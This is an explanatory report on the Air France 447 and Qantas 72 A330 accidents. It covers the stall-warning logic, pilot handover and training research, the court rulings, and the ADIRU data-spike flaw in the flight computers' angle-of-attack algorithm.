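When a blocked probe clears, its speed reading jumps back up. The display has an arrow that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead from recent changes. The second speed reading recovered suddenly, which made the arrow on the right display show acceleration for several seconds around the start of the continuous stall warning, although the aircraft was slowing. A recovering sensor can therefore create a false trend even after its readings are correct.

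The aircraft also began to shake about two seconds after the stall warning started. This was probably buffet, the vibration that turbulent flow over the wing produces near a stall. In later Airbus test flights under similar conditions, the shaking at about 10 degrees angle of attack was strong enough to deter the pilots from pulling back further on the stick. Air France 447 reached that angle six seconds after the continuous stall warning began. On an A330, buffet occurs only near a stall, but the pilots had learned to associate it with excessive speed as well. Fifty-one seconds after the warning started, the pilot flying said, "I have the impression we have speed", and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

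Neither pilot could reliably tell from the sidesticks what the other was doing. The sidesticks are on opposite sides of the cockpit, and each pilot would have had difficulty seeing the other's inputs at night. About 46 seconds into the continuous stall warning, the co-pilot who was not flying took control without clearly announcing it, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately.

### Why did the stall warning stop and start?

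The stall warning failed in two ways, and the first failure lasted only a few seconds. The warning sounded briefly at 02:10:10 and again at 02:10:13. Given the real speed and angle of attack, it should have continued until about 02:10:15 and sounded again from 02:10:17 to 02:10:19. The BEA explains that all three probes iced up for a moment. The resulting low Mach readings raised the warning threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle of attack, so the alarm stopped. The crew heard only two short warnings, which are easy to dismiss as false alarms.

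The second failure came from the rule that treats the angle of attack as invalid when all the measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. It worked like this:

1. The aircraft stalled and the angle of attack rose above 40 degrees. The air was now reaching the forward-facing pitot probes at a steep angle from below, and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots.
2. Because of the low speeds, the system marked all three angles of attack as invalid.
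3. The warning computer no longer had a valid angle to use, so the alarm stopped, although the aircraft was deep in a stall.
4. When the pilot pushed the stick forward, the nose dropped and the angle of attack decreased. The measured speeds rose, and at least one angle became valid again.
5. That angle was still at least 35 degrees, far above the threshold, so the alarm came back.
6. When the pilot pulled the nose up again, the measured speeds fell and the alarm stopped.

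The warning therefore worked contrary to what a pilot would expect, coming on when the nose was lowered, which was the correct action, and stopping when it was raised. After the first silence, the warning started again ten times. On at least two of those occasions, around 02:12:52 and 02:13:52, the pilot flying responded by pulling the nose up. AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) reports that the alarm sounded more than 70 times, presumably counting each repetition within a single warning.

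The stall warning stopped at an especially bad time, within seconds of the captain entering the cockpit at about 02:11:42. It had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain had not seen how the situation developed, and the two co-pilots could tell him only that they had lost control and did not understand why. Léopold Sartorius, who led the BEA's work on the aircraft's systems, used an animation of the instruments to show that pitch and thrust, the two values a pilot would normally check, did not reveal the problem either (Rosenkrans, 2012, *Time to Reflect*). The nose was only moderately high, and the thrust looked fine. With no angle-of-attack display, the captain would have had to infer the stall by comparing the raised nose with the rapid descent.

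Even so, the 60-knot rule probably did not cause the loss of the aircraft. The crew had already failed to react correctly to almost a minute of continuous warning, and the angle of attack was over 40 degrees when the rule first took effect. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by then, though elsewhere it left open a small chance for an extremely determined crew that understood the situation. The rule made that understanding much less likely.

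The rule treated low measured speed as a sign that the vanes were unreliable, but a deep stall can also cause low measured speed. On this flight, the true angle of attack exceeded the threshold every time the alarm sounded. Severe icing could also leave pilots with neither a correct airspeed nor a stall warning if it pushed all three measured speeds below 60 knots while the vanes still worked.

### What did the BEA recommend, and what changed?

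The final report contains five recommendations about these features. All five are addressed to EASA, the European regulator:

| Feature | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Crossbars that return automatically | Review when they may return, and whether a pilot should have to switch them back on |
| Crossbars that call for a climb during a stall warning | Make them disappear or give suitable orders when the warning sounds |
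| No message naming the airspeed fault | Study a dedicated warning for when the computers' monitoring detects such a fault |
| A stall warning that depends on sound | Decide when a dedicated visual sign must accompany it |
| The 60-knot cut-out | Review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds |

The BEA had already asked EASA and the FAA in 2011 to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display for pilots. It also recommended that recorders store the crossbar positions and the data on the right-hand display, which investigators had to reconstruct for this flight.

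The probes changed first. Air France fitted its first aircraft with a newer model of Thales probe on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash, and finished replacing the older model by 11 June. EASA had reviewed the icing incidents before the accident and decided not to require a change. After the accident, it banned the older model from the A330 and A340 and allowed the newer Thales model in only one of the three positions. Air France fitted Goodrich probes in two positions that August and in the third early the next year. EASA also proposed new certification rules that covered ice crystals, which the old test conditions had not represented well.

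In December 2010, EASA told crews not to re-engage the autopilot until the speeds had been consistent with the flight conditions for 30 seconds. It later replaced this instruction with the new PRIM software. The US Department of Transportation published a matching order for operators in the United States. These measures addressed a danger that Air France 447 did not face, because its crew never re-engaged the autopilot.

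In its 2017 directive on the A330's flight control software, EASA describes how the flight director crossbars can return when two wrong speeds agree, but the protection it describes stops only the autopilot from engaging. The software also improves detection of blocked angle-of-attack vanes, which is a different failure. The directive does not mention the 60-knot rule.

The regulator, EASA, and the accident investigators, the BEA, also disagreed about how serious the original fault was. Before the accident, EASA had classified the loss of airspeed data as a major failure, two classes below catastrophic. Afterwards, its test pilots tried multiple probe blockages in an Airbus simulator and confirmed that classification. The BEA objected that it relied on assumptions about pilots' responses that had not held on Air France 447.

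## Can pilots be expected to take over at that moment?

EASA classifies the loss of airspeed data as a major failure, but that classification depends on pilots coping with it. They have to fly by hand, recognise what has failed and find the right procedure while several alarms sound. The Air France 447 crew did not manage this, so the BEA's human-factors group asked whether another crew in the same situation would probably have responded the same way.

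### What does a handover assume?

Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed begins with steps that pilots carry out from memory. They switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight director, then set a fixed pitch and thrust. In cruise the target pitch is 5 degrees, slightly above Air France 447's cruising pitch and far below the 16 degrees it later reached. The pilots then look up more exact values in a handbook and work out which air data source is wrong.

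The memory items apply only if the false speed endangers the flight, so a pilot has to judge the danger before knowing which part of the procedure to use. Air France asked Airbus about this in September 2008, after several icing incidents. Airbus replied that crews should follow the procedure but needed the memory items only when safety was compromised, which in its view was not the case in cruise. Air France had also split the procedure into two documents. A crew that judged the flight safe and went straight to the second document found no reminder there to switch off the automatic systems, including the flight director.

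According to the BEA, people respond to an anomaly by reflex, by applying a rule or by reasoning from what they know. A reflex needs only a familiar trigger, but to apply a rule, pilots must first identify the situation correctly. Reasoning can be slow because they may have to rebuild their whole picture of the flight. The BEA lists five conditions that give a crew a good chance of responding as designers expect, and none of them fully held on Air France 447.

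| Condition | Air France 447 |
|---|---|
| The signs stand out enough to interrupt what the crew is doing | The autopilot alarm stood out much more than the false speeds |
| The signs are credible and relevant | The first stall warnings were very short, and the co-pilot who was not flying probably thought them irrelevant |
| The crew can identify the anomaly very quickly, or special training makes up for missing information | No message named the fault, and the training had not covered this case |
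| The crew has rehearsed the memory items until noticing the anomaly is enough to trigger them | Each pilot had one recorded A330 session on the subject |
| Nothing suggests a different action | The flight director called for a climb |

The conditions also depend on one another. The usual safety model treats stabilising the aircraft and then diagnosing the fault as two separate safeguards. But pilots struggling to control the aircraft have little attention left for diagnosis, and pilots who do not understand what is happening may make the wrong control inputs. The BEA concluded that a profound surprise can disable both safeguards together. This resembles a common-cause failure in sensors, but it happens in the crew. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it made its own assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

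### What did other crews do?

The BEA compared reports and statements from crews in seventeen similar events. The crews found the situation hard to analyse and rarely called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Some could not decide which procedure to use because there were so many warnings. Others were certain that the speeds were wrong, so they saw no use for a procedure whose title called them "unreliable". The stall warning surprised many crews, who tended to think it inconsistent with the rest of what they saw. Some crews, however, concentrated on pitch and thrust first.

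Only two of those flights were also among the 13 for which the BEA studied recorded flight data. In the group of 13, neither the recordings nor the pilots' accounts showed any crew applying the memory items or the rest of the procedure. The flight directors stayed on, and nobody tried to set a pitch of 5 degrees. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and two of these blamed the angle-of-attack readings instead.

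All 13 aircraft nevertheless stayed within their safe range of flight. The pilots did not use the procedure meant to protect them, but they gave priority to the flight path and either held a cruise attitude or descended. Five crews descended deliberately after a stall warning, one by 3,500 feet, which gave them more margin. The faults were also fairly brief. In alternate law, a pilot who made few pitch inputs could often wait for the probes to clear if thrust was adequate.

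One earlier flight came closer to what happened on Air France 447. In November 2003, at least two probes iced up on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, and one moved the stick to its stop. Over four minutes the load factor swung between −0.26 g and 1.96 g, and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees. But this crew responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

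#### What can such a sample prove?

These events are weak evidence of how often crews survive, because the BEA chose flights for which it had the crew's own account, which pilots who died could not have supplied. Even without that bias, 13 flights would be too few to estimate the survival rate well. If one such event in five ended in a crash, a sample of 13 would still contain no crashes about one time in 18.

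The same sample is much stronger evidence about the procedure. If half of all crews normally applied it and the crews acted independently, the chance that none of 13 would do so is one in 8,192. The crews were not fully independent, since several flew for the same airlines and had probably had similar training. Still, this record is very hard to reconcile with a safety analysis that relies on crews applying the procedure.

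Before the accident, Air France pilots reported nine such events between May 2008 and March 2009, seven of them with a stall warning. Two captains wrote that the failure could be destabilising. The airline checked recordings for signs of lost control and interviewed most of the pilots, and in autumn 2008 it decided that the events had no immediate effect on safety. After the accident, it searched its flight data and found six more events for which no pilot had filed a safety report.

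The BEA reported that the airline, Airbus and the authorities considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. They looked only at how the flights ended, so they did not notice that crews kept failing to use the procedure that was meant to be the safeguard.

### What had the Air France 447 crew practised?

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in an A330 simulator. The captain did the exercise in March 2008, one co-pilot did it in December 2008, and the other co-pilot, who was the pilot flying, did it in February 2009, only four months before the accident.

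The exercise had little in common with the real event. It took place shortly after take-off from Rio, in normal law and with no alarms. Some pilots recalled that no failure messages appeared because all the air data sources gave the same wrong speed. Air France and Airbus defended the choice of scenario, arguing that nobody can train for a fault in every phase of flight and that errors near the ground are the most dangerous. According to the briefing booklet, the central warning screen would show a failure or false data, apart from exceptional cases. The booklet also listed the stall warning as an aid pilots could use.

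Stall training had similar gaps. The two co-pilots had encountered stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions while qualifying on the smaller A320. Those sessions took place at about 10,000 feet and concentrated on how the protections work in normal law. In the alternate law exercises, the trainees knew the warning was coming and had prepared their response. The training did not teach them how close an airliner in high cruise is to its stall angle, or what an unexpected warning is like. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

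An internal Air France safety review suggests that the problem went beyond one crew. It found that some long-haul pilots, and some who had joined straight from initial training, had poor handling skills. Government inspectors had found nothing specific to criticise on check flights, but the BEA notes that crews know what inspectors expect and generally manage to fly that way while being watched.

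### Why does reliable automation make taking over harder?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating part of a task can make the rest harder for people. Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, but they then leave operators the work they could not automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Most of Bainbridge's examples came from industrial plants, though the paper also discusses aircraft.

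Bainbridge gave several reasons why people do this badly:

- Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one.
- People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn useful strategies only by trying them and seeing the results.
- Someone who has been controlling a process has an up-to-date picture of it, while someone who takes over suddenly has to build that picture first. Plant operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift for this reason.
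- People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens.

A takeover also tends to come when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and is likely to have neither. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the greatest investment in training.

Air France 447 fits much of this argument. The pilots had little experience of flying by hand at cruising altitude because the autopilot normally did it, and they had to start doing so while the aircraft was rolling and its instruments were wrong. Bainbridge also warned that automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. The pilots of Flight 447 could tell that the autopilot had disconnected, but the reason wasn't obvious.

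Bainbridge did not claim that automation makes systems less safe overall. An autopilot may prevent more errors than it causes, even if the remaining ones are harder to handle. The argument also does not establish which skills fade fastest, and that affects what pilots should practise. Hand flying would help with stick control, but it might do little for a pilot who cannot tell which instrument is wrong.

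### What do simulator experiments show?

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler, 2014) tested this with sixteen airline pilots, who flew routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

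That result supports part of Bainbridge's argument and qualifies the rest. Most of these pilots had kept their manual flying skills better than their cognitive skills. The result does not show how well they would have flown at high altitude in alternate law, where control is more delicate and few pilots have any practice.

Casner, Geven and Williams tested how surprise affects pilots in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They gave 18 airline pilots three abnormal events covered in regular training, including a stall. Each pilot faced every event once in the form used in training and once at a less predictable moment. The pilots responded correctly and similarly to the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the event was unexpected. The researchers concluded that pilots may be memorising a response to the training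 session itself and getting little practice in recognising the event and choosing what to do.

A Dutch group led by Annemarie Landman found a similar effect for stalls in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Twenty airline pilots practised stall recovery in a moving simulator, then recovered from one stall they expected and one they did not. When the stall surprised them, they had more difficulty following the recovery steps they had just practised.

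In a second paper that year, *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, Landman and colleagues distinguished startle from surprise. Startle is a brief, reflex-like response to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud alarm. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they observe, and it lasts until they find an explanation that fits. On this account, startle could help explain the pilots' first abrupt stick movements on Air France 447. The minutes of confusion that followed look more like surprise that the pilots never resolved.

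All these experiments used small groups. Pilots who enter a simulator for a study also know that something may go wrong, so a real emergency would probably surprise them more. The experiments are therefore good evidence that surprise degrades trained responses, but they cannot show how often this would happen in airline service.

### Who was responsible?

French law separates safety investigations from criminal ones. As the Flight Safety Foundation reported, the BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, said many people had wrongly expected the BEA to name those responsible. That was the job of the courts, which have disagreed with one another.

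Investigating magistrates dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019 for lack of evidence, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. The victims' families appealed and won a trial, at which the prosecutors argued that a conviction was "impossible". The court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found some acts of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The prosecutors then appealed.

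On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum €225,000, according to the court's summary (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* quotes the ruling as holding them "solely and entirely responsible".

The defence had argued that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash and so broke the causal link between the companies' conduct and the deaths. The Cour d'appel de Paris rejected this outright, saying that the evidence did not support the argument and that the faults it had found against Airbus ruled it out. It also found Air France negligent because the airline's training, including on the procedure for iced pitot probes, was missing or unsuitable for the situation the crew met. According to the court's published reasoning, this negligence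 contributed indirectly, but with certainty, to the situation that led to the deaths.

Airbus replied that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), it announced an appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court. Air France said it would also appeal, pointing out that its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", according to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. The Cour de cassation examines points of law and does not retry the facts, and the convictions cannot become final until it has ruled. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the pilots' union SNPL welcomed the convictions as an essential step in recognising who was responsible.

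#### Could better training have changed the outcome?

The two courts differed mainly over causation. Nobody can rerun the flight with a better-trained crew, so any answer depends on the recordings and on comparisons with other crews.

Several facts favour the companies. The pilots' inputs caused the climb, the aircraft followed its control law, and a suitable procedure existed. Air France's manual explained high-altitude flight in 38 pages. Other crews, some from the same airline, had the same kind of fault and kept their aircraft under control without using the procedure. So poor training for this fault was not enough by itself to cause a crash.

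But the comparison also weakens the case against the pilots. The BEA found that any crew would naturally have been surprised by the disconnection, and that failing to use the procedure was not specific to this crew. It thought other crews might also have ignored the first stall warning. It could easily explain the first sharp pull on the stick as the result of shock and a lack of practice at altitude. For the continued nose-up inputs, it offered several possible explanations, including turbulence and overload, without settling on one.

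The evidence does not support blaming only the pilots, since much of what they did was typical and their training had not prepared them for the situation. It is less clear whether the evidence supports "solely and entirely" as a description of how the accident happened, because the BEA's sequence of causes includes inappropriate control inputs that other crews did not sustain. A court can still hold a company legally responsible for a death that also depended on someone else's mistake.

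### How did training change, and does it work?

In summer 2009, Air France added a simulator session in which its pilots practised the unreliable-airspeed manoeuvre in cruise as well as at take-off, flew by hand at high altitude in alternate law, approached a stall until the warning sounded, and landed without airspeed readings. That September, Airbus recommended that other airlines also train crews to fly by hand and use the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, in both normal and alternate law.

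The industry also changed how it taught stall recovery. Older exercises often had pilots apply full thrust and lose as little height as possible, which can work for an approach to a stall near the ground. At high altitude the engines have little thrust to spare, so the revised procedure has pilots lower the nose first, then add thrust as needed.

The BEA asked EASA to make regular practice in manual flying and stall recovery compulsory, including at high altitude. It also asked for training scenarios that included surprise and for simulators that reproduced abnormal situations more faithfully. In the United States, a 2013 FAA rule required airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. European airlines have had to include upset prevention and recovery in recurrent training since 2016, and new European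 airline pilots have also had to take a course in a real aeroplane since December 2019.

Some experimental evidence supports adding surprise to pilot training. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues split 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten and had both practise handling control problems in a simulator. One group knew what to expect, while the other met varied problems without warning. The second group did better when both later faced a new, unexpected problem. This suggests that how pilots practise affects whether they can use a skill outside the training session, but the test came soon after training, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts.

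It is much harder to show that the new training has prevented accidents. Losses like Air France 447 were already very rare, and airlines replaced the most vulnerable probes during the same period, so a fall in accidents could come from fewer icing failures rather than better responses to them. Investigators could test the training more directly by using recordings of the events that still occur to check whether crews identified the fault and controlled pitch and thrust, not only whether the aircraft landed safely. In 2012, the BEA recommended that EASA make this kind of operational and human-factors analysis mandatory.

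## How did one faulty unit out of three make Qantas 72 dive?

On Qantas 72, the PRIMs accepted a false angle of attack and the protection against stalling acted on it, whereas on Air France 447, nearly eight months later, the PRIMs rejected the air data and removed that protection. The Qantas aircraft, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. It was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air when ADIRU 1 began sending wrong values at 04:40:26 UTC. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The nose suddenly dropped two minutes and one second after the first bad data, and again less than three minutes later.

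| | First pitch-down | Second pitch-down |
|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 04:42:27 | 04:45:08 |
| Lowest pitch | 8.4° nose down | 3.5° nose down |
| Lowest vertical acceleration | −0.80 g | +0.20 g |
| Largest nose-down elevator movement | 10.3° | 5.4° |
| Height lost | 690 ft in 23 seconds | 400 ft in 15 seconds |
| Time for which the stick had no effect | About 1.8 seconds | About 2.8 seconds |

When vertical acceleration falls below zero, anyone not wearing a seat belt rises towards the ceiling. The ATSB estimates that it reached about −1.2 g at the rear of the cabin. More than 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and at least 23 were out of their seats. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

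Airbus's simulations showed that the recorded elevator movements fully explained the dive, so turbulence had played no part. The captain's stick inputs could not explain those movements, which left the PRIMs as the remaining possible cause. Yet ADIRUs 2 and 3 worked normally throughout the flight, and comparing data from all three ADIRUs should have protected the aircraft against one faulty unit.

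### How did the PRIMs choose an angle of attack?

For most air data, the PRIMs used the median of the three values. They treated angle of attack differently because of where the vanes are. Vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, the two right-hand vanes can agree with each other and both be wrong, and a median would then follow them. The PRIMs therefore averaged one vane from each side, and used the third only for checking. According to the ATSB, they sampled the angles every 40 milliseconds and applied these rules:

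1. **Average.** Use the average of angles 1 and 2, and limit how fast the result can change.
2. **Hold.** If angle 1 or 2 differs too much from the median of all three, ignore the current readings and keep using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. **Reject.** If any of the three angles differs too much from the median for more than one second without a break, reject that ADIRU's air data for the rest of the flight. If the rejected unit is 1 or 2, unit 3 takes its place in the average.
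4. **Resume.** When the hold ends, take the current average of the two angles in use as the new value, without limiting the change and without first comparing the angles with the median.

The last rule contained the flaw, although there was a reason for it. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could fly on an old angle of attack during a manoeuvre, so the PRIMs had to take a fresh reading then. The rate limit did not apply to that first reading, presumably because the true angle might have changed a good deal during the hold.

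### What if a second spike arrives as the hold ends?

A spike is a brief jump to a wrong value and back. The table compares two spikes with a constant error of the same size. The angles come from Airbus's simulation of the first pitch-down, in which the second spike continued for 0.4 seconds after the hold ended. The other times are invented.

| Time | Two spikes: angle 1 | Two spikes: value the PRIMs use | Constant error: angle 1 | Constant error: value the PRIMs use |
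|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3°, hold begins | 50.6° | 2.3°, hold begins |
| 0.3 s | 2.3° | 2.3°, held | 50.6° | 2.3°, held |
| Just after 1.0 s | 2.3° | 2.3°, held | 50.6° | 2.3°, held; unit 1 rejected |
| 1.1 s | 50.6° | 2.3°, held | Ignored | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | About 26°, hold ends | Ignored | 2.3°, from units 2 and 3 |
| 1.6 s | 2.3° | Begins to fall slowly from 26° | Ignored | 2.3° |

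If the error is constant, the PRIMs apply the rejection rule 0.2 seconds before the hold ends, so unit 3 has already replaced the bad unit when they next take a fresh reading.

When there are two spikes, the first is too short for the PRIMs to reject the unit. The second begins during the hold, so it does not start a new hold. When the hold ends, the PRIMs average 50.6 degrees from unit 1 with 2.3 degrees from unit 2 and get about 26 degrees. They use that average until the second spike ends, less than a second after it began, which is too soon for them to reject the unit.

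A lasting fault was therefore less dangerous than an intermittent one. A single spike would also have been harmless, because angle 1 would have been correct again when the hold ended. A steadily drifting angle would have had little effect before it reached the limit and triggered the hold.

#### How unlikely was the timing?

A unit that spikes often has many chances to produce this timing. The flight recorder sampled angle 1 once a second. In the twelve minutes after the first spike, 29 of about 720 samples showed 50.6 degrees, or roughly one in 25. If the spikes came at random, a spike would be present at the end of about one hold in 25. A false value would then be likely within a few dozen holds.

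This is only a rough estimate, because the recorder missed most of the 16 values that the ADIRU sent each second. It also can't apply to every such fault, because in September 2006 the same ADIRU, on the same aircraft, produced false stall warnings for 30 minutes with no reported effect on the flight path.

### Which protections moved the elevators?

An angle of 26 degrees would mean that the wing had stalled, and two functions responded. High-angle-of-attack protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and anti-pitch-up compensation added another 6. The compensation is needed because the tips of a swept wing can stall first at high Mach number, which moves the lift forward and tends to raise the nose further. It works only above Mach 0.65 with the landing gear and flaps retracted. Together, the two commands explain the recorded elevator movement of about 10 degrees, out of a possible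 15.

The captain pulled the stick back about a second after the dive began, but the elevators did not respond until the angle of attack the PRIMs were using had fallen below the level that triggered the two functions. Airbus had included the rate limit to keep sudden errors out of the calculation, but once an error was in, the limit slowed the return to the correct value and so delayed the elevators' response.

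The dive would have been smaller if the spike had been larger, above about 58 degrees. With angle 2 at 2.3 degrees, a spike that large would have pushed the PRIMs' angle past 30 degrees, and they would have reverted to alternate law. Alternate law has no high-angle-of-attack protection, so only the 6-degree order would have remained.

The danger was also limited near the ground. The compensation does not operate at approach speeds, and below 500 feet the protection acts only after the angle has been too high for two seconds. The PRIMs would have rejected a unit whose error lasted that long. In simulations of a false order just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the crew did not respond.

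#### Why didn't the spare computers help?

All three PRIMs used the same algorithm and received data from the same ADIRUs, so switching PRIMs did not remove the flaw. The two channels inside each PRIM disagreed during the dive, but only because they sampled the angles at slightly different moments. By then the elevators had already moved. PRIM 1 lost control of the elevators, PRIM 3 shut down, and PRIM 2 took over.

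The crew reset PRIM 3, following the instruction on the central warning screen. The second pitch-down then occurred while PRIM 2 was in control. Airbus had to simulate at least four spikes and two holds to reproduce it. This time the resulting faults left no PRIM able to run normal law, so the aircraft reverted to alternate law partway through the pitch-down. The reversion removed the protection's 4-degree order and left the compensation's 6-degree order, which is close to the recorded 5.4 degrees.

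The crew could have prevented the dives by switching off the air data part of ADIRU 1. But the screen showed a fault only in the unit's inertial part, along with many other cautions, and the crew were also getting false stall and overspeed warnings. The ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected them to find the right switch in two minutes.

### Where did 50.6 degrees come from?

The vane was working. Between spikes, angle 1 and the other air data from ADIRU 1 were correct. The error arose later, when the unit's processor module turned the measurements into messages.

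An ADIRU sends each value as a 32-bit message. Eight bits form a label that identifies the quantity, such as altitude or angle of attack. Others carry the number, and two show whether it is valid. The ATSB found that the faulty unit had probably sent some numbers under the wrong label.

The aircraft's altitude explains the first spike. The bit that stands for 32,768 feet in an altitude message stands for 45 degrees in an angle-of-attack message, and the bit for 4,096 feet stands for 5.625 degrees. An altitude of 37,000 feet uses both bits, plus some much smaller ones that the flight recorder did not keep for angle of attack. Without those smaller bits, the altitude read as an angle is 45 + 5.625 = 50.625 degrees, exactly the recorded value. The first of the 16.875-degree spikes came later, during the descent, and matches the altitude at that moment, 12,492 feet, in the same way.

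The evidence is stronger for Mach number, where 88 per cent of the false values matched the altitude exactly, including during the descent. The angle-of-attack spikes fitted less well. One 50.6-degree spike came after the aircraft had left 37,000 feet, and the later 16.9-degree spikes did not match the altitude at the time. Some values may have stayed in the unit's memory from earlier, or come from a quantity that nobody recorded.

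#### Why did the unit mark the data as valid?

The ADIRU checked that its values were within a plausible range before it combined each number with its label. The recordings support this order, because the unit sent two Mach values of 1.016 marked as valid, although its own limit was 1. A range check after that step would still have missed the angle-of-attack spikes, which fell within the allowed range of −40 to +90 degrees.

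Each message also carried a parity bit, which lets the receiver detect some kinds of damage in transmission. The hardware added this bit after the processor assembled the message, so a wrong number under a correct-looking label passed the parity check. The unit did detect that its inertial data were wrong and marked nearly all of them invalid.

A sensor fault, such as an iced pitot probe or a jammed vane, makes the measurement itself wrong, often for seconds or minutes. A computer fault like this one can turn a correct measurement into an unrelated number, then restore the correct value a fraction of a second later. Airbus had designed its algorithm to handle a runaway angle of attack, which a faulty sensor might produce, and the algorithm handled that case well.

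#### What started the fault?

Investigators never found the trigger. Tests and analysis showed that most of the possible causes were unlikely, including a software bug, corrupted software, a simple hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference. The public had suspected a naval radio station near Learmonth, because all three known cases of the fault had happened in the same broad region. But where the faults happened, the station's signals were several orders of magnitude weaker than the ADIRU could tolerate.

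The one possible cause left open was a single event effect, in which a high-energy particle from the atmosphere strikes a chip and changes the data stored in it. The processor modules in the two affected ADIRUs had no circuit for detecting and correcting such errors in memory, although later modules did. The ATSB had too little evidence to say whether a particle was involved, and testing the affected units at a suitable facility was not feasible.

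The pattern of failures suggests that some units had a hardware weakness. The fault occurred in one unit in September 2006 and October 2008, then in a second unit in December 2008. The second unit's processor module came from the batch made just before the first unit's. More than 8,000 units of this model were in service, so if the fault had occurred at random, the chance of the second case affecting the same unit as the first would have been about one in 8,000. Any weakness must have been slight, because both units passed extensive tests and the fault disappeared each time someone switched the unit off and on again.

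### Was the failure rare enough?

The ATSB classed the pitch-down as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, because it caused serious injuries but was very unlikely to destroy the aircraft. The limit for a hazardous failure is one in 10 million flight hours. The A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with this algorithm, and Qantas 72 was the only case in which false data from one ADIRU had made the aircraft dive. That gives a rate of

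1 / 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour,

or about a third of the limit.

The arithmetic is right, but one event is weak evidence of the true rate. Even if such events happened at exactly the permitted rate, there would be about a 23 per cent chance of seeing no more than one in that many hours. The record is therefore consistent with the design having met the requirement, but it doesn't rule out a true rate somewhat above the limit.

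The design very probably missed Airbus's own target. Airbus told the investigators that it had aimed for less than one such failure in a billion hours, which is the limit for catastrophic failures. At that rate, the chance of seeing even one in 28 million hours would be about one in 36.

A fleet average also hides differences between aircraft. The one that dived had flown 20,040 hours, and its ADIRU 1 had developed the data-spike fault twice. The average for that model of ADIRU was three cases in 128 million hours. Flying on that aircraft was probably much riskier than the average suggests, although nobody could have known it at the time. After the 2006 event the unit passed its checks, and since the flight controls had behaved normally, there was no obvious reason to investigate further.

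### Why did reviews and tests miss the flaw?

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing a different one. The A330 and A340 originally had the same angle-of-attack algorithm as the smaller A320, with no 1.2-second hold. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, the two right-hand vanes briefly gave wrong readings at the same time, and the computers rejected the left vane, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to prevent this and added the hold.

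In their safety assessment, the engineers had listed a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and classed it as hazardous, but they missed a way it could happen. The only cause they found was two ADIRUs sending false angles at the same time, and they put the probability of that below one in a billion per hour. Airbus had also considered runaway values and spikes from a single unit, and concluded that the algorithm could handle them.

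Each of the usual methods had a gap:

- **Working forwards from known faults.** Engineers list the ways in which a component can fail, then trace the effects of each. The ADIRU maker, Northrop Grumman, had not listed repeated spikes in data marked as valid. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen very few on any one flight.
- **Working backwards from the bad outcome.** Engineers ask what could produce it, so the answer depends on what they think of. The ATSB could not establish, nearly 20 years later, exactly why this search had failed.
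- **Simulation and testing.** The tests covered the problem from the 1991 flight and repeated earlier tests to make sure that the change had broken nothing else. There was no test with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because nobody had identified that pattern as a risk.
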